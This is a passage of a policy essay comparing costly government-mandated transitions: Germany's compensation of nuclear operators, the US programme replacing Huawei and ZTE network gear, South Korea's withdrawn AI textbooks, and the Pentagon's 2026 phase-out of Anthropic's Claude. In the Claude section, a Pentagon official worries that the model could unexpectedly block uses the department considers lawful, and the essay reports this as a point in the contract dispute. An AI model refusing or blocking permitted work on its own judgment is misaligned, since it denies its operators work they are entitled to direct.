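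Parliament could therefore cancel the 1,804 TWh of allowances without compensating the companies. The companies had not earned these allowances, which were a political decision in their favour, and could not have reorganised their businesses around them in three months. They objected that parliament had reversed itself without learning anything new about the safety of German reactors. The court agreed that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in Germany. But it held that how much risk to accept is largely a political question when an accident is extremely unlikely but potentially enormous, and that parliament may respond when the public changes its mind.

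### What it had to make good

The 2002 allowances had much stronger protection because they were part of a transitional arrangement and compensated owners for losing the right to run their reactors indefinitely. The closing dates left two companies unable to use all their allowances.

Vattenfall would lose about 46 TWh, roughly 30% of its original allowance. Most of this belonged to Krümmel, a reactor near Hamburg that the 2011 law closed after 27 years, although lawmakers had meant every reactor to have about 32. Krümmel had been out of service, and the state argued that the loss was the owners' own fault. The court disagreed, because the 2002 law had set no dates and the owners had been under no pressure to generate quickly. RWE would lose between 36 and 42 TWh. It had received a large allowance for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had already shut for good, in exchange for dropping a lawsuit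 and a licence application.

RWE and Vattenfall had too little running time to use up their electricity allowances, while E.ON and EnBW had more than they needed, and the court found no good reason for the difference. RWE and Vattenfall could in theory have sold their unused allowances to the other two. But with only two possible buyers, and E.ON holding at least two-thirds of the buying power, the buyers could largely dictate the price.

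The combined loss equalled about eight and a half years of one reactor's output, out of the 262 years that the 2002 law had allowed. The judges noted that parliament could have avoided the loss by arranging the closing dates differently, without changing the final date.

The state also had to compensate owners for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. RWE argued that it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 without refitting it further if parliament had not extended its life. The court protected only investments made between 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government gave notice of the moratorium. The coalition parties had promised the extension a year before the vote, but the court held that companies that invest because of a promise or a bill do so at their own risk.

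This constitutional protection does not guarantee that a favourable market will last, so a wind-power company that had expanded because reactors were due to close would probably have had no claim when the 2010 law allowed them to run longer. Carmakers that built electric cars early are in a similar position when regulators relax the targets.

### A repair that never took effect

The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament could extend the lives of some reactors, make it possible to sell allowances on reasonable terms, or pay the owners compensation. Any payment had to be adequate but did not have to cover the full loss.

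Parliament chose to pay the owners. Its law of July 2018 was to take effect once the European Commission had approved it under the EU's subsidy rules or had stated in a "binding communication" that no approval was needed. The government received an informal letter from Commission officials and announced that the law was in force. Vattenfall complained, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the law had never taken effect, because EU rules expressly describe such letters as non-binding. The court held that a law's start may depend on an event only in special circumstances, and only if everyone can tell what the condition means and when it has been met. It noted that the draft law on ending coal power also made some provisions wait for the Commission, but deliberately left out the word "binding".

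Even if it had taken effect, the 2018 law would have been inadequate. It required owners to try to sell their allowances before they could claim compensation, but did not specify what terms they had to accept. An owner offered a bad price would have had to accept it or risk getting nothing. According to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*, the companies would not have known the amount of compensation until 2023.

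When the 2020 ruling came out, environment minister Svenja Schulze called the matter a "marginal issue" about some hypothetical claims (Clean Energy Wire's *Court forces Germany to revisit phase-out compensation for nuclear operators*). Less than four months later, the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion in compensation.

### The claim in Washington

As a foreign investor, Vattenfall could also bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border energy investments. It did so in May 2012 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* gives the amount claimed as €4.7 billion. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) describes the question as whether owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closes their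 plants before the end of their economic life. The three arbitrators stressed that they were not judging whether Germany should have nuclear power.

The arbitrators never answered the question, because the settlement ended the case after nine years. Germany's defence had cost €25.5 million by April 2021, including €8.8 million for forensic accountants, according to the federal environment ministry (BMU, 2021).

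### Who received what

The government signed a contract with the four companies on 25 March 2021, and the Bundestag passed the matching law in June, three years after the court's deadline. The companies dropped all their cases and gave up the right to bring new ones on the subject. The table gives the amounts in millions of euros, from the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021).

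| Company | Unusable 2002 allowances | Investments made for the 2010 extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The state paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that a company could no longer generate. For RWE's 25.9 TWh, that came to €860 million. BMU explains that the price was an estimate of the profit a typical operator would have made, based on electricity prices and the costs of an actual reactor. After 30% tax, the price is equivalent to €23.25 per megawatt-hour.

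E.ON also agreed to buy 13 TWh of Vattenfall's allowances at €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the state paid Vattenfall another €19.30 per megawatt-hour to reach the €33.22 it considered fair (BMU's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*). E.ON's price was about 42% of that amount, which suggests that the court was right about the buyers' power.

The companies had asked for much more. In 2016 a newspaper put their claims at about €19 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire. They applied for about €280 million for the devalued investments and got half. E.ON received €42.5 million, although it said in 2016 that it had spent several hundred million euros because of the extension (Flux Energie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court*).

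Critics still thought the sum too high. Boué (2021) argues in *Vattenfall vs. Germany* that investors usually inflate their claims, and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won the arbitration. In that case the government saved little by settling. But Vattenfall would have been owed something even without the arbitration, because the constitutional court had already ordered compensation, and BMU says the arbitration did not influence the amount. The Bundestag's environment committee asked whether the bill took account of the court's view that compensation need not cover the full loss. BMU replied that the price stayed within what the constitution required. But the price was an estimate of the whole lost profit, so the government does not appear to have used the discount the court had allowed.

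### Why the reversal was expensive

Cancelling the 2010 extension accounts for only €142.5 million, or 6%, of the compensation. The other 94% arose because the 2011 law also set fixed closing dates and closed Krümmel immediately. If parliament had simply restored the 2002 rules, the owners could have used their original allowances, and the state would have owed money only for the investments wasted by the cancellation.

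Germany could still have corrected the mistake cheaply after 2016. The allowances that nobody would use came to about 61 TWh, or six years of output from one reactor. In its 2021 bill, the government concedes that extending the lives of individual reactors could have reduced the cost, but rejects the idea because parliament wanted to end nuclear power as early as possible. Germany in effect paid about €2.3 billion to avoid those six years of output. Whether that was worth it depends on how one values a small chance of a very large accident.

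The 2002 law had compensated owners by giving them time to recover their investment. Suppose a reactor costs €3.2 billion to build and its earnings repay €100 million a year, ignoring interest. The state can close it after 32 years without leaving the owner a loss. If the state closes it after 27.4 years, Krümmel's age in 2011, €460 million is still outstanding and the owner has a strong case for payment. Each extra year of notice reduces the claim at no cost to the treasury, but the public bears the risk for another year and more waste accumulates.

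The court held that once lawmakers have granted owners a transitional period, a change in political opinion is not enough to justify shortening it. They may shorten it only if keeping it would threaten serious harm to important public interests. A state that grants a long transition to avoid paying compensation may therefore still have to pay if a later government wants to move faster.

### Coal plants and auctions

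In the nuclear case, officials had to estimate what the owners had lost, which the owners knew better than the officials did. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power partly avoided this problem. Owners of hard-coal plants bid in auctions the amount they would accept to close. The regulator took the bids that cut emissions at the lowest cost, below a maximum price that fell over the years. After the auctions, the state could order the remaining plants to close without compensation, so an owner who held out for more risked getting nothing.

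Suppose one plant is worth €20 million to its owner and another is worth €90 million to its owner. If officials negotiate with each owner separately, both will probably claim €90 million. If the owners compete and the state needs to close only one plant, the owner of the €20 million plant has a reason to ask for less than €90 million, because a higher bid could lose.

An auction can still pay for closures that would have happened anyway, and it does not necessarily remove the oldest plants. One of the first winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015.

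Auctions also need enough bidders, and two companies owned most of the plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. The government therefore negotiated their payments directly, much as it did with the nuclear companies. Critics objected that rising carbon prices were already making lignite unprofitable, so the state was compensating the owners for profits they might never have earned.

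## Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from rural US networks

The US Congress promised from the start to pay small telephone and internet companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, whereas Germany settled what it owed its nuclear companies only ten years after ordering their reactors to close. But Congress at first approved less than two-fifths of the money the carriers needed. The deadline has since slipped by years, and a few carriers now have until 2027.

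Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make the radios, switches and routers in communications networks. American officials feared that China's government could use the equipment to spy or to disrupt service. Small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap, according to PhoneArena's *Some U.S. telecom firms still have Huawei and ZTE gear*. Rural towers serve few customers, so the price of equipment adds more to each customer's bill. Large national carriers had mostly avoided the two companies, especially after a congressional committee warned against them in 2012. Of the 86 companies in the federal removal programme, 85 have two million customers or fewer, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026).

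The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 created a programme that people in the industry call "rip and replace". A carrier that joins must remove, replace and dispose of its Huawei and ZTE equipment within a year of receiving its first payment. The programme targets named suppliers and not a kind of technology, as did the Pentagon's later removal of the AI model Claude, so other companies already sold substitutes.

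### Less than two-fifths of the cost

In 2020, before carriers had applied, Congress voted $1.9 billion to reimburse them for removing the equipment. The FCC then approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The agency gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer and allotted each of them 39.5% of its approved costs. Dividing the money among all the approved companies would have covered about 38%, but Level 3, the only larger company, got nothing at first.

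Suppose a carrier had 40 towers and needed $250,000 to replace the equipment on each, or $10 million in total. Its first allotment of $3.95 million would cover 15 towers. The other 25 would still run on Huawei equipment, so the carrier would not have complied. It could borrow the remaining $6.05 million without knowing whether Congress would ever cover the debt, or remove the equipment from the 25 towers without replacing it and leave their customers without a signal. Fully funding about two-fifths of the carriers would have cost roughly the same and let them replace all their Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the rest would have received nothing.

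Viaero Wireless, a Colorado carrier, had until 18 November 2023 to remove the equipment. That May it told the FCC it could not afford to finish, because Congress had provided only 40% of the money. In October the FCC (2023) gave Viaero and four other carriers more time. The FCC continued to grant such extensions, each of up to six months, until Congress acted.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, the exact amount of the programme's funding shortfall. The FCC borrowed all of it in March 2025 and raised funding for every small carrier still in the programme to 100% of its approved costs. As in the television switch, the government spent the proceeds of an airwave auction before holding it, this time through a loan. The auction in June 2026 brought winning bids of $3.572 billion, and the FCC repaid the Treasury by September (Broadband Breakfast's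 *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026)).

### A clock that started again

The original rules gave carriers a year from approval to draw their first payment and another year to finish. The FCC approved the small carriers' applications in July 2022, so without extensions the last of them would have had to finish by about July 2024. On 8 May 2025 the agency sent each active small carrier a first payment from the new money and counted the year to finish from that date. This gave all of them until 8 May 2026, including any that were already late.

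A deadline that runs from the first payment also depends partly on when a company draws the money. The FCC allotted Level 3 the last of the borrowed funds, about 30% of its approved costs, in April 2025. Level 3 received its first payment in May 2026, so it has until May 2027 to finish the work.

The shortfall probably explains most of the delay before 2025. By 29 May 2026, three weeks after the new deadline, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress had voted in 2020, which seems to count against this explanation. But the programme reimburses carriers for costs they have already incurred, so claims lag behind the work, and a carrier sure of only 39.5% reimbursement cannot safely sign contracts for a whole network. The shortfall explains less of the delay after that, although funding all the small carriers at once may have set them competing for the same parts and crews.

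### Where the work stood in 2026

By mid-June 2026, small carriers had certified that the work was finished for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42%. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 22 applications had reached a later step, starting the closing paperwork, up from 13 the previous December. *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) compares the 53 with the earlier 13, which suggests a sudden rush because the two figures count different steps. The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so its next count is due in mid-December.

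Most of the other applications were on extended time. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an FCC order of 1 May, gave 27 companies up to six more months on 65 applications, 22 of them Viaero's. Four more companies got extensions in June. In their latest status reports, 35% of carriers described trouble getting equipment, twice the share in December. Another 15% lacked workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites.

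Viaero was short of antennas and of power distribution units, which data centres were also buying in large numbers. It cannot send a crew to a tower until every part has arrived, so one late component can delay several sites. It was also competing with larger carriers for qualified tower crews. Viaero promised to take down all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, more than seven weeks after its extended deadline of 8 November.

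Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land. A permit there typically takes 15 months, longer than the year the law allows, and at some sites it has taken 30 or 51 months. Some federal permits then limit the work to three months a year or less. Extra money would not have helped at these sites once the year had begun, but Union could have applied for more permits during the three years of underfunding if it had been sure the money would come.

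The FCC caused some of the delays. It had stopped payments to two carriers, Flat Wireless and SI Wireless, and then accepted that as a reason to give them more time. Eltopia Communications, one of the four carriers in June, said late reimbursement was holding up a shipment of new equipment. Slow payment does not seem to have been widespread, since the agency took about 14 days on average to review a claim in early 2026.

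### Removed but not replaced

The one-year deadline covers three tasks, and the carriers that missed it varied widely in how much they had done of the task that matters most for security. The table shows where seven of them told the FCC they stood in spring 2026.

| Carrier | Old equipment | Main work left |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Wireless | All destroyed | Installing the new network |
| Nemont | All removed and disposed of | Tower work and testing |
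| Velocity | All removed and disposed of | Buying three mobile cell sites |
| Advantage | All removed | Installing three late components |
| Southern Ohio | All removed and replaced | Disposal |
| Pine Belt | Switched off, some still on a tower | Removal, and approval for a new tower |
| Gogo | Still in use | Testing and switching to the new network |

Pine Belt could not work on one tower because a migratory bird had nested there, and the owner did not expect to remove the nest until September. Nemont had to send back a truckload of replacement equipment that had been damaged in transit, and it waited four months for cables.

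The FCC describes removal as the programme's core goal, yet it counts an application as complete only when the carrier has finished all three tasks. The 42% therefore understates how many networks no longer contain Huawei or ZTE equipment. An earlier, separate deadline for removal would have shown this progress, and the FCC could have enforced it against carriers that were able to remove the old equipment first. It would not have suited carriers such as Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft and has to keep its old network until the new one is ready because it cannot run both at once. Gogo's supplier was already many months late with the software.

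### The "no fault" test

The FCC may extend a carrier's time only if the carrier cannot finish "due to no fault" of its own. The carrier must describe the obstacle, show how it prevented completion, show what the carrier did in response, and explain how it will meet a new date. It must support this with documents such as emails from suppliers. All carriers report their progress every 90 days, and those with extensions must also give a timeline and explain any expected overrun. The law also allows a general six-month extension if replacement equipment is too scarce for the programme as a whole.

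When Congress gave the railways more time for automatic braking, it required them to have installed all their hardware first. The FCC instead considers what caused the delay, which is an easier test for a company that started late. Advantage ordered its last equipment in November 2025, seven months after the FCC had allotted it full funding. The supplier promised delivery in February, then postponed it three times, finally to 18 May. The FCC accepted these delays as grounds for more time and did not discuss in its order whether Advantage should have bought the equipment sooner.

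The FCC has refused extension requests, but so far with little effect on the deadlines. In March 2026 it rejected requests from WorldCell and a Texas school district, Waxahachie. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) described this as a tougher stance, but both applicants were free to apply again. WorldCell, which had asked for an extension until 31 August, sent a more detailed request that blamed a worldwide shortage of memory chips, and on 1 May the FCC granted it that date.

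In May, and again in June, the FCC wrote that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. By 8 September, extensions had expired for seven of the 27 companies in the May order, and four of those had received a second extension, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026). One of the four, NfinityLink, has until March 2027, but its new supplier may need up to 12 months to deliver the equipment, so the company may well ask for a third extension. The other 20 companies' extensions ended between 31 October and 8 November. A carrier deciding how hard to press its suppliers has reason to expect more time if it keeps good records.

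A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the breach must repay everything it has received and leave the programme, and it may lose access to other federal subsidies. This threat is not very credible, because repayment could bankrupt a small carrier that has already spent the money on a new network, and its customers might lose their service.

The fines have been small. In May the FCC proposed fining Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. Three weeks earlier, it had given the company six more months. Texas 10 certified that it had finished but could not confirm that it had disposed of some equipment, and it settled with the FCC for $10,000. Utah Broadband agreed to pay $11,000 over a similar failure, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. None of the three companies had to pay for being late.

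### Britain's 2027 date

In July 2020 the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and in October 2022 it made this binding through legal notices. It does not compensate them for the cost, but seven years is long enough for them to replace some of the equipment when it would have needed replacing anyway. American carriers are paid, but they have to scrap working equipment within a year of receiving the money.

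The British rule also has interim milestones, which the American programme lacks. The most important was to remove Huawei from the core, the central part of a network that manages calls, data and customer accounts. The government first set the deadline for January 2023, then moved it to the end of that year because operators had warned that, given the pandemic and supply problems, rushing could cause outages. BT, the country's largest operator, had finished most, but not all, of the work by then. The interim date slipped even though no government payment was involved, so underfunding cannot be the only reason such work runs late.

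The final date, a year away, has not moved. Britain's large operators can spread the cost over millions of customers, so their progress does not show that carriers like Nemont or Pine Belt could have managed without help.

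## South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's Ministry of Education set a date for schools to start using AI textbooks that nobody had yet built, whereas American carriers that had to remove Huawei equipment could buy replacements that other companies already sold. From March 2025, pupils in certain years were to learn maths, English and computing from textbooks with built-in AI that adjusts to each child. The ministry told publishers in October 2023 that every school would have to adopt them.

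The textbooks arrived on time, but schools no longer had to use them. In January 2025 the ministry had made them optional for that year, and in August, after one semester, parliament removed their status as textbooks.

### What the software did

The ministry set out the design in its 2023 plan for the programme, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)*. Each textbook runs in a web browser and records which questions a pupil gets wrong, how long they spend on a topic and which parts they skip. It uses these records to estimate what the pupil has understood and to pick the next exercise. Slower pupils get more practice on basic concepts, and faster ones get essay or discussion tasks. In the plan's mock-up, a child gets 92% of simple additions right but only 55% of subtractions that need borrowing, so the child should practise subtraction.

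Teachers get a dashboard for the whole class and for each pupil, and parents get a simpler version. In another mock-up, a pupil's results in English reading have fallen by 15 points in a month. The dashboard lists likely causes (weak vocabulary about travel and food, and trouble with infinitives) and suggests 15 vocabulary questions and a video.

In March 2025 the textbooks were due in maths and English for the third and fourth years of elementary school, and in maths, English and computing for the first year of middle and high school. Special education was also due a Korean-language textbook. Older pupils would follow in 2026 and 2027, and subjects such as science and history by 2028. The ministry left out the youngest two years, and also ethics, music, art and physical education.

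### The government's case

South Korean families spent a record 26 trillion won, about $20 billion, on private tuition in 2022. In an interview, *Minister turns to AI classes to cool competition in education* (Park and Cho, 2023), education minister Lee Ju-ho argued that state schools could offer every child the individual attention that only some parents could buy. The ministry's plan said that teachers with dozens of pupils end up teaching to the middle of the class, and that if software handled individual practice, they would have more time for discussion and for pupils' emotional needs. The plan also promised subtitles and screen descriptions for disabled pupils, and translation for the roughly 169,000 pupils from multicultural families.

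This is a reasonable argument for trying AI tutoring, but it provides little evidence that these particular textbooks would work, and the ministry's own figures were a reason for doubt. Schools already had digital textbooks without AI, and in 2022 only 8.7% of high school pupils and 15.2% of middle school pupils logged in to them. The plan attributed this partly to how little the digital books differed from the printed ones, which the AI features were supposed to change.

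### A mandate without a trial

The ministry had been more careful with the older digital textbooks. Between 2014 and 2017 it tried them in 296 research schools and checked their effects before offering them to ordinary schools. For the AI textbooks, the ministry planned to do most of the evaluation after the launch. A panel of 880 teachers would monitor them from 2025, and researchers would follow the results for up to ten years.

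The World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, a favourable account, describes trials of prototypes in selected schools as part of the ministry's approach. But in December 2025 the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, found that the ministry had gone ahead without a pilot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. The ministry had made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 meetings with outsiders later in 2023, but did not ask pupils, parents or teachers whether or when to introduce the textbooks, or whether to make them compulsory.

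A universal mandate makes it harder to compensate for the lack of a trial. If every school starts in the same month, researchers have no similar schools without the product for comparison, and a school that finds it useless cannot show the ministry that by refusing to buy it. The ministry expected subscription fees to rise from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion in 2028, for a total of about 2.8 trillion won ($2 billion) over the four years. A pilot would have postponed any benefits by a year, which seems a small loss compared with that spending.

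Development was also rushed. In August 2023 the ministry invited publishers to submit textbooks, but it did not supply key technical specifications until December, and the auditors said publishers then had to redesign their systems. Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, said printed textbooks take 18 months to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for use, while the AI textbooks were given 12, three and three. The ministry approved 76 AI textbooks from 12 applicants on 29 November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily, which left schools about three months to choose and prepare.

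### The retreat

In October 2024 the heads of the regional education offices, which would have to pay the fees, asked the ministry to slow down (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal*). In November a teachers' union and civic groups sued the minister for abuse of authority, arguing that he had ignored teachers, parents and the risks to children's data. Parents also worried about screen time. The ministry dropped Korean and home economics from the plan and postponed social studies and science to 2027 (World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025)). But it kept the core subjects compulsory, and the same month it sent regional offices a manual on that basis.

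In December the opposition Democratic Party, which had a majority in parliament, passed a bill that reclassified the AI textbooks as "educational material", which schools did not have to use. Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, vetoed it. The textbooks were the flagship education policy of President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had by then been suspended after his attempt to impose martial law.

The provincial council in Gyeonggi cut the budget for AI textbooks from 52.9 to 32.9 billion won, and an official there thought the council had taken the vetoed bill into account, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Facing 'Educational Material' Downgrade Risk* reports. In January 2025 the ministry made adoption voluntary for the year but continued to encourage it. In February it said that regions where more schools had signed up would have a stronger claim to "digital tutors", the staff who help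 classes use the software (Asia Business Daily's *If AI Textbook Adoption Rate Is Low, Special Support Cut?*).

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April. Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party, who had promised to rescind the policy, won the next election, so a second bill no longer faced a likely veto. The law that passed on 4 August limits textbooks to printed books and e-books, and classifies "learning support software using intelligent information technology" as educational material. The People Power Party, now in opposition, called it a setback for classroom innovation that would hurt disadvantaged pupils (The Korea Times, 2025).

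Any school could legally keep using the AI textbooks, but the law also removed the financial basis for the subscriptions. A computing teacher quoted in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) said it was "almost impossible to use them in class" without that money.

### Few pupils used them

According to Kang's figures in Rest of World, 37% of schools used the AI textbooks in the first semester and 19%, or 2,095 schools, used them in the second. Other reports put the first-semester share nearer 30%. The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks* reports that 1,843 of 6,339 elementary schools used them, with lower rates in middle and high schools.

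Adoption closely tracked local politics. In the conservative city of Daegu, where Yoon had won 75% of the vote, 98% of schools used at least one AI textbook, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong (Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*).

The auditors checked log-in records from schools that had adopted the textbooks and found that most pupils rarely or never used them. The records covered March to the end of May 2025, about 60 school days. On average, 60% of pupils had never logged in, and only 8.1% had used the software on more than ten days. If the 8.1% rate held in all the adopting schools, around 3% of the country's pupils in the relevant year groups were regular users.

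Daegu gives some idea of what the full mandate would have produced, because nearly all its schools took part and 99% of its pupils registered. *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 ‘강제 논란’* (진, 2025) reported the log-in rates a member of parliament read out at a hearing that October. They look similar to the national rates for the older digital textbooks, although the ministry may have counted the two differently.

| School level | Older digital textbooks, whole country, 2022 | AI textbooks, Daegu, 2025 |
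|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 13.1% (years 3–6) | 14.2% (year 3) |
| Middle | 15.2% (all years) | 12.2% (year 1) |
| High | 8.7% (all years) | 7% (year 1) |

The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers at schools that had adopted the textbooks. Of these, 85.5% had never used them or had stopped. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that the product was just a digital copy of the printed book with no great benefit. The same complaint about the older digital textbooks had appeared in the plan two years earlier.

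No published study appears to have measured whether pupils learned more with the AI textbooks. The textbooks were used so little that a comparison of whole schools would probably not have detected an effect. If 8% of pupils were regular users and their test scores rose by a fifth of a standard deviation, a good result for a school programme, the school average would rise by less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Researchers could compare regular users with their classmates, but the keenest pupils and teachers probably used the software most, which would bias the comparison.

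The most favourable evidence is a survey by the publishers and their trade association, in which more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful, and worries about literacy and focus were more than twice as common among non-users (Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025)). The sponsors had an interest in a positive result, and most teachers who disliked the textbooks had stopped using them, so they would not have counted as active users. Some teachers did like them, including Kim Cha-myung, an elementary school teacher near Seoul, who told Rest of World that they saved time and helped struggling pupils, though he also thought the ministry had rushed the programme.

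### What the publishers lost

The government spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the programme, including devices and teacher training, some of which schools can still use. The publishers invested about 800 billion won ($567 million), and much of that has no other obvious use. A company that develops a substitute for a banned product may still find buyers if the ban lapses, but Korean school textbooks have only one market, and the education ministry decides who can sell in it.

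By a rough calculation, the 2025 fees of 336 billion won expected under the mandate would have covered about 42% of the publishers' investment in a single year. If fees fell in line with the number of schools using the textbooks, the publishers would have earned around 94 billion won that year, or 12% of their investment, and much less afterwards. American makers of digital television converter boxes also depended on a government date, but Congress had written both the date and the subsidy into law before they built the boxes. The Korean publishers were relying on what officials had told them at a meeting, which the officials could withdraw without asking parliament.

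The publishers' legal claims have gone badly so far. Several publishers sued in April 2025 to cancel the switch to voluntary adoption. On 23 July 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the case brought by two of them, Chunjae Textbook and YBM, which said they were considering an appeal (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). The court found the suit inadmissible (*gakha*), so it did not rule on whether the ministry had acted lawfully. Three weeks later the same court dismissed Chunjae's separate suit over the ministry's notice on textbook fees (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026). The publishers' committee had also announced plans for a damages suit and a constitutional complaint. Germany's constitutional court did not protect nuclear companies that had invested in reliance on a political promise, and the publishers' position looks similar.

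Chunjae, YBM and other companies have since reduced their development staff, according to 박 (2026) in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*. In the first nine months of 2026, Visang Education spent 37% less on research than a year earlier and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both. Some of that fall would have come anyway once a large project ended. But the ministry has offered the industry no new support, and companies that have lost money on one government promise will probably want a contract before they act on another.

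### Why it failed

The change of government explains how the programme ended, but not most of its problems. Yoon's own ministry made the textbooks voluntary five months before the election. His opponents could already pass a bill against them, and the election removed the veto. Without the change of government, the textbooks would probably have kept their legal status and some of their funding, and the ministry might have tried to make them compulsory again in 2026, but pupils would still have had little reason to log in.

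There is strong evidence that the short lead time hurt the quality of the AI textbooks. Publishers started without specifications, and teachers had a few months to prepare. But pupils also hardly used the older digital textbooks, which had gone through years of development and a trial, so more time alone might only have produced a better product that few people used.

Evidence of errors and extra work is weaker. Pupils and teachers described factual mistakes, technical faults that delayed lessons, and difficulty following what each pupil was doing, but nobody seems to have counted the mistakes or timed the extra work. The teachers in the audit most often gave a different reason for not using the textbooks. These complaints probably did more to turn parents and politicians against the programme than to keep pupils from logging in.

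The lack of a trial is the best-supported cause. A trial in a few dozen schools could have shown within one semester that most pupils would not log in and that teachers saw little difference from the printed book, before the publishers had spent most of their money. The ministry could then have changed the product or dropped the mandate at much lower cost. The auditors told the ministry to run a pilot before introducing any new type of textbook, and to set technical standards before inviting publishers to apply.

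The timetable would have been politically risky even without martial law, because it ran to 2028 and Yoon's term was due to end in 2027. In 2023 Lee Ju-ho had said the next administration should continue the reform because it was a long-term task.

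## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave his department six months to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. American analysts relied on Claude to sort intelligence, and by early March were using it in a war with Iran, whereas Korean schools had barely used the software their government ordered them to adopt. The department told the BBC in early October that it had stopped, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline.

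### The dispute

Claude is a large language model, a program that can summarise, write and carry out tasks after being trained on huge amounts of text. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude's developer, Anthropic, won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

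Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. A senior official quoted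 in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) added that the two categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that the limits concerned broad areas of use and not operational decisions.

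On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would name it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, which no American company had received before.

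### A date that moved twice

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the later deadlines through internal memos.

| Issued in 2026 | Order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo to the whole department | 2 September |
| 2 April | Second memo to the whole department | 29 September |
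| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 1 September |

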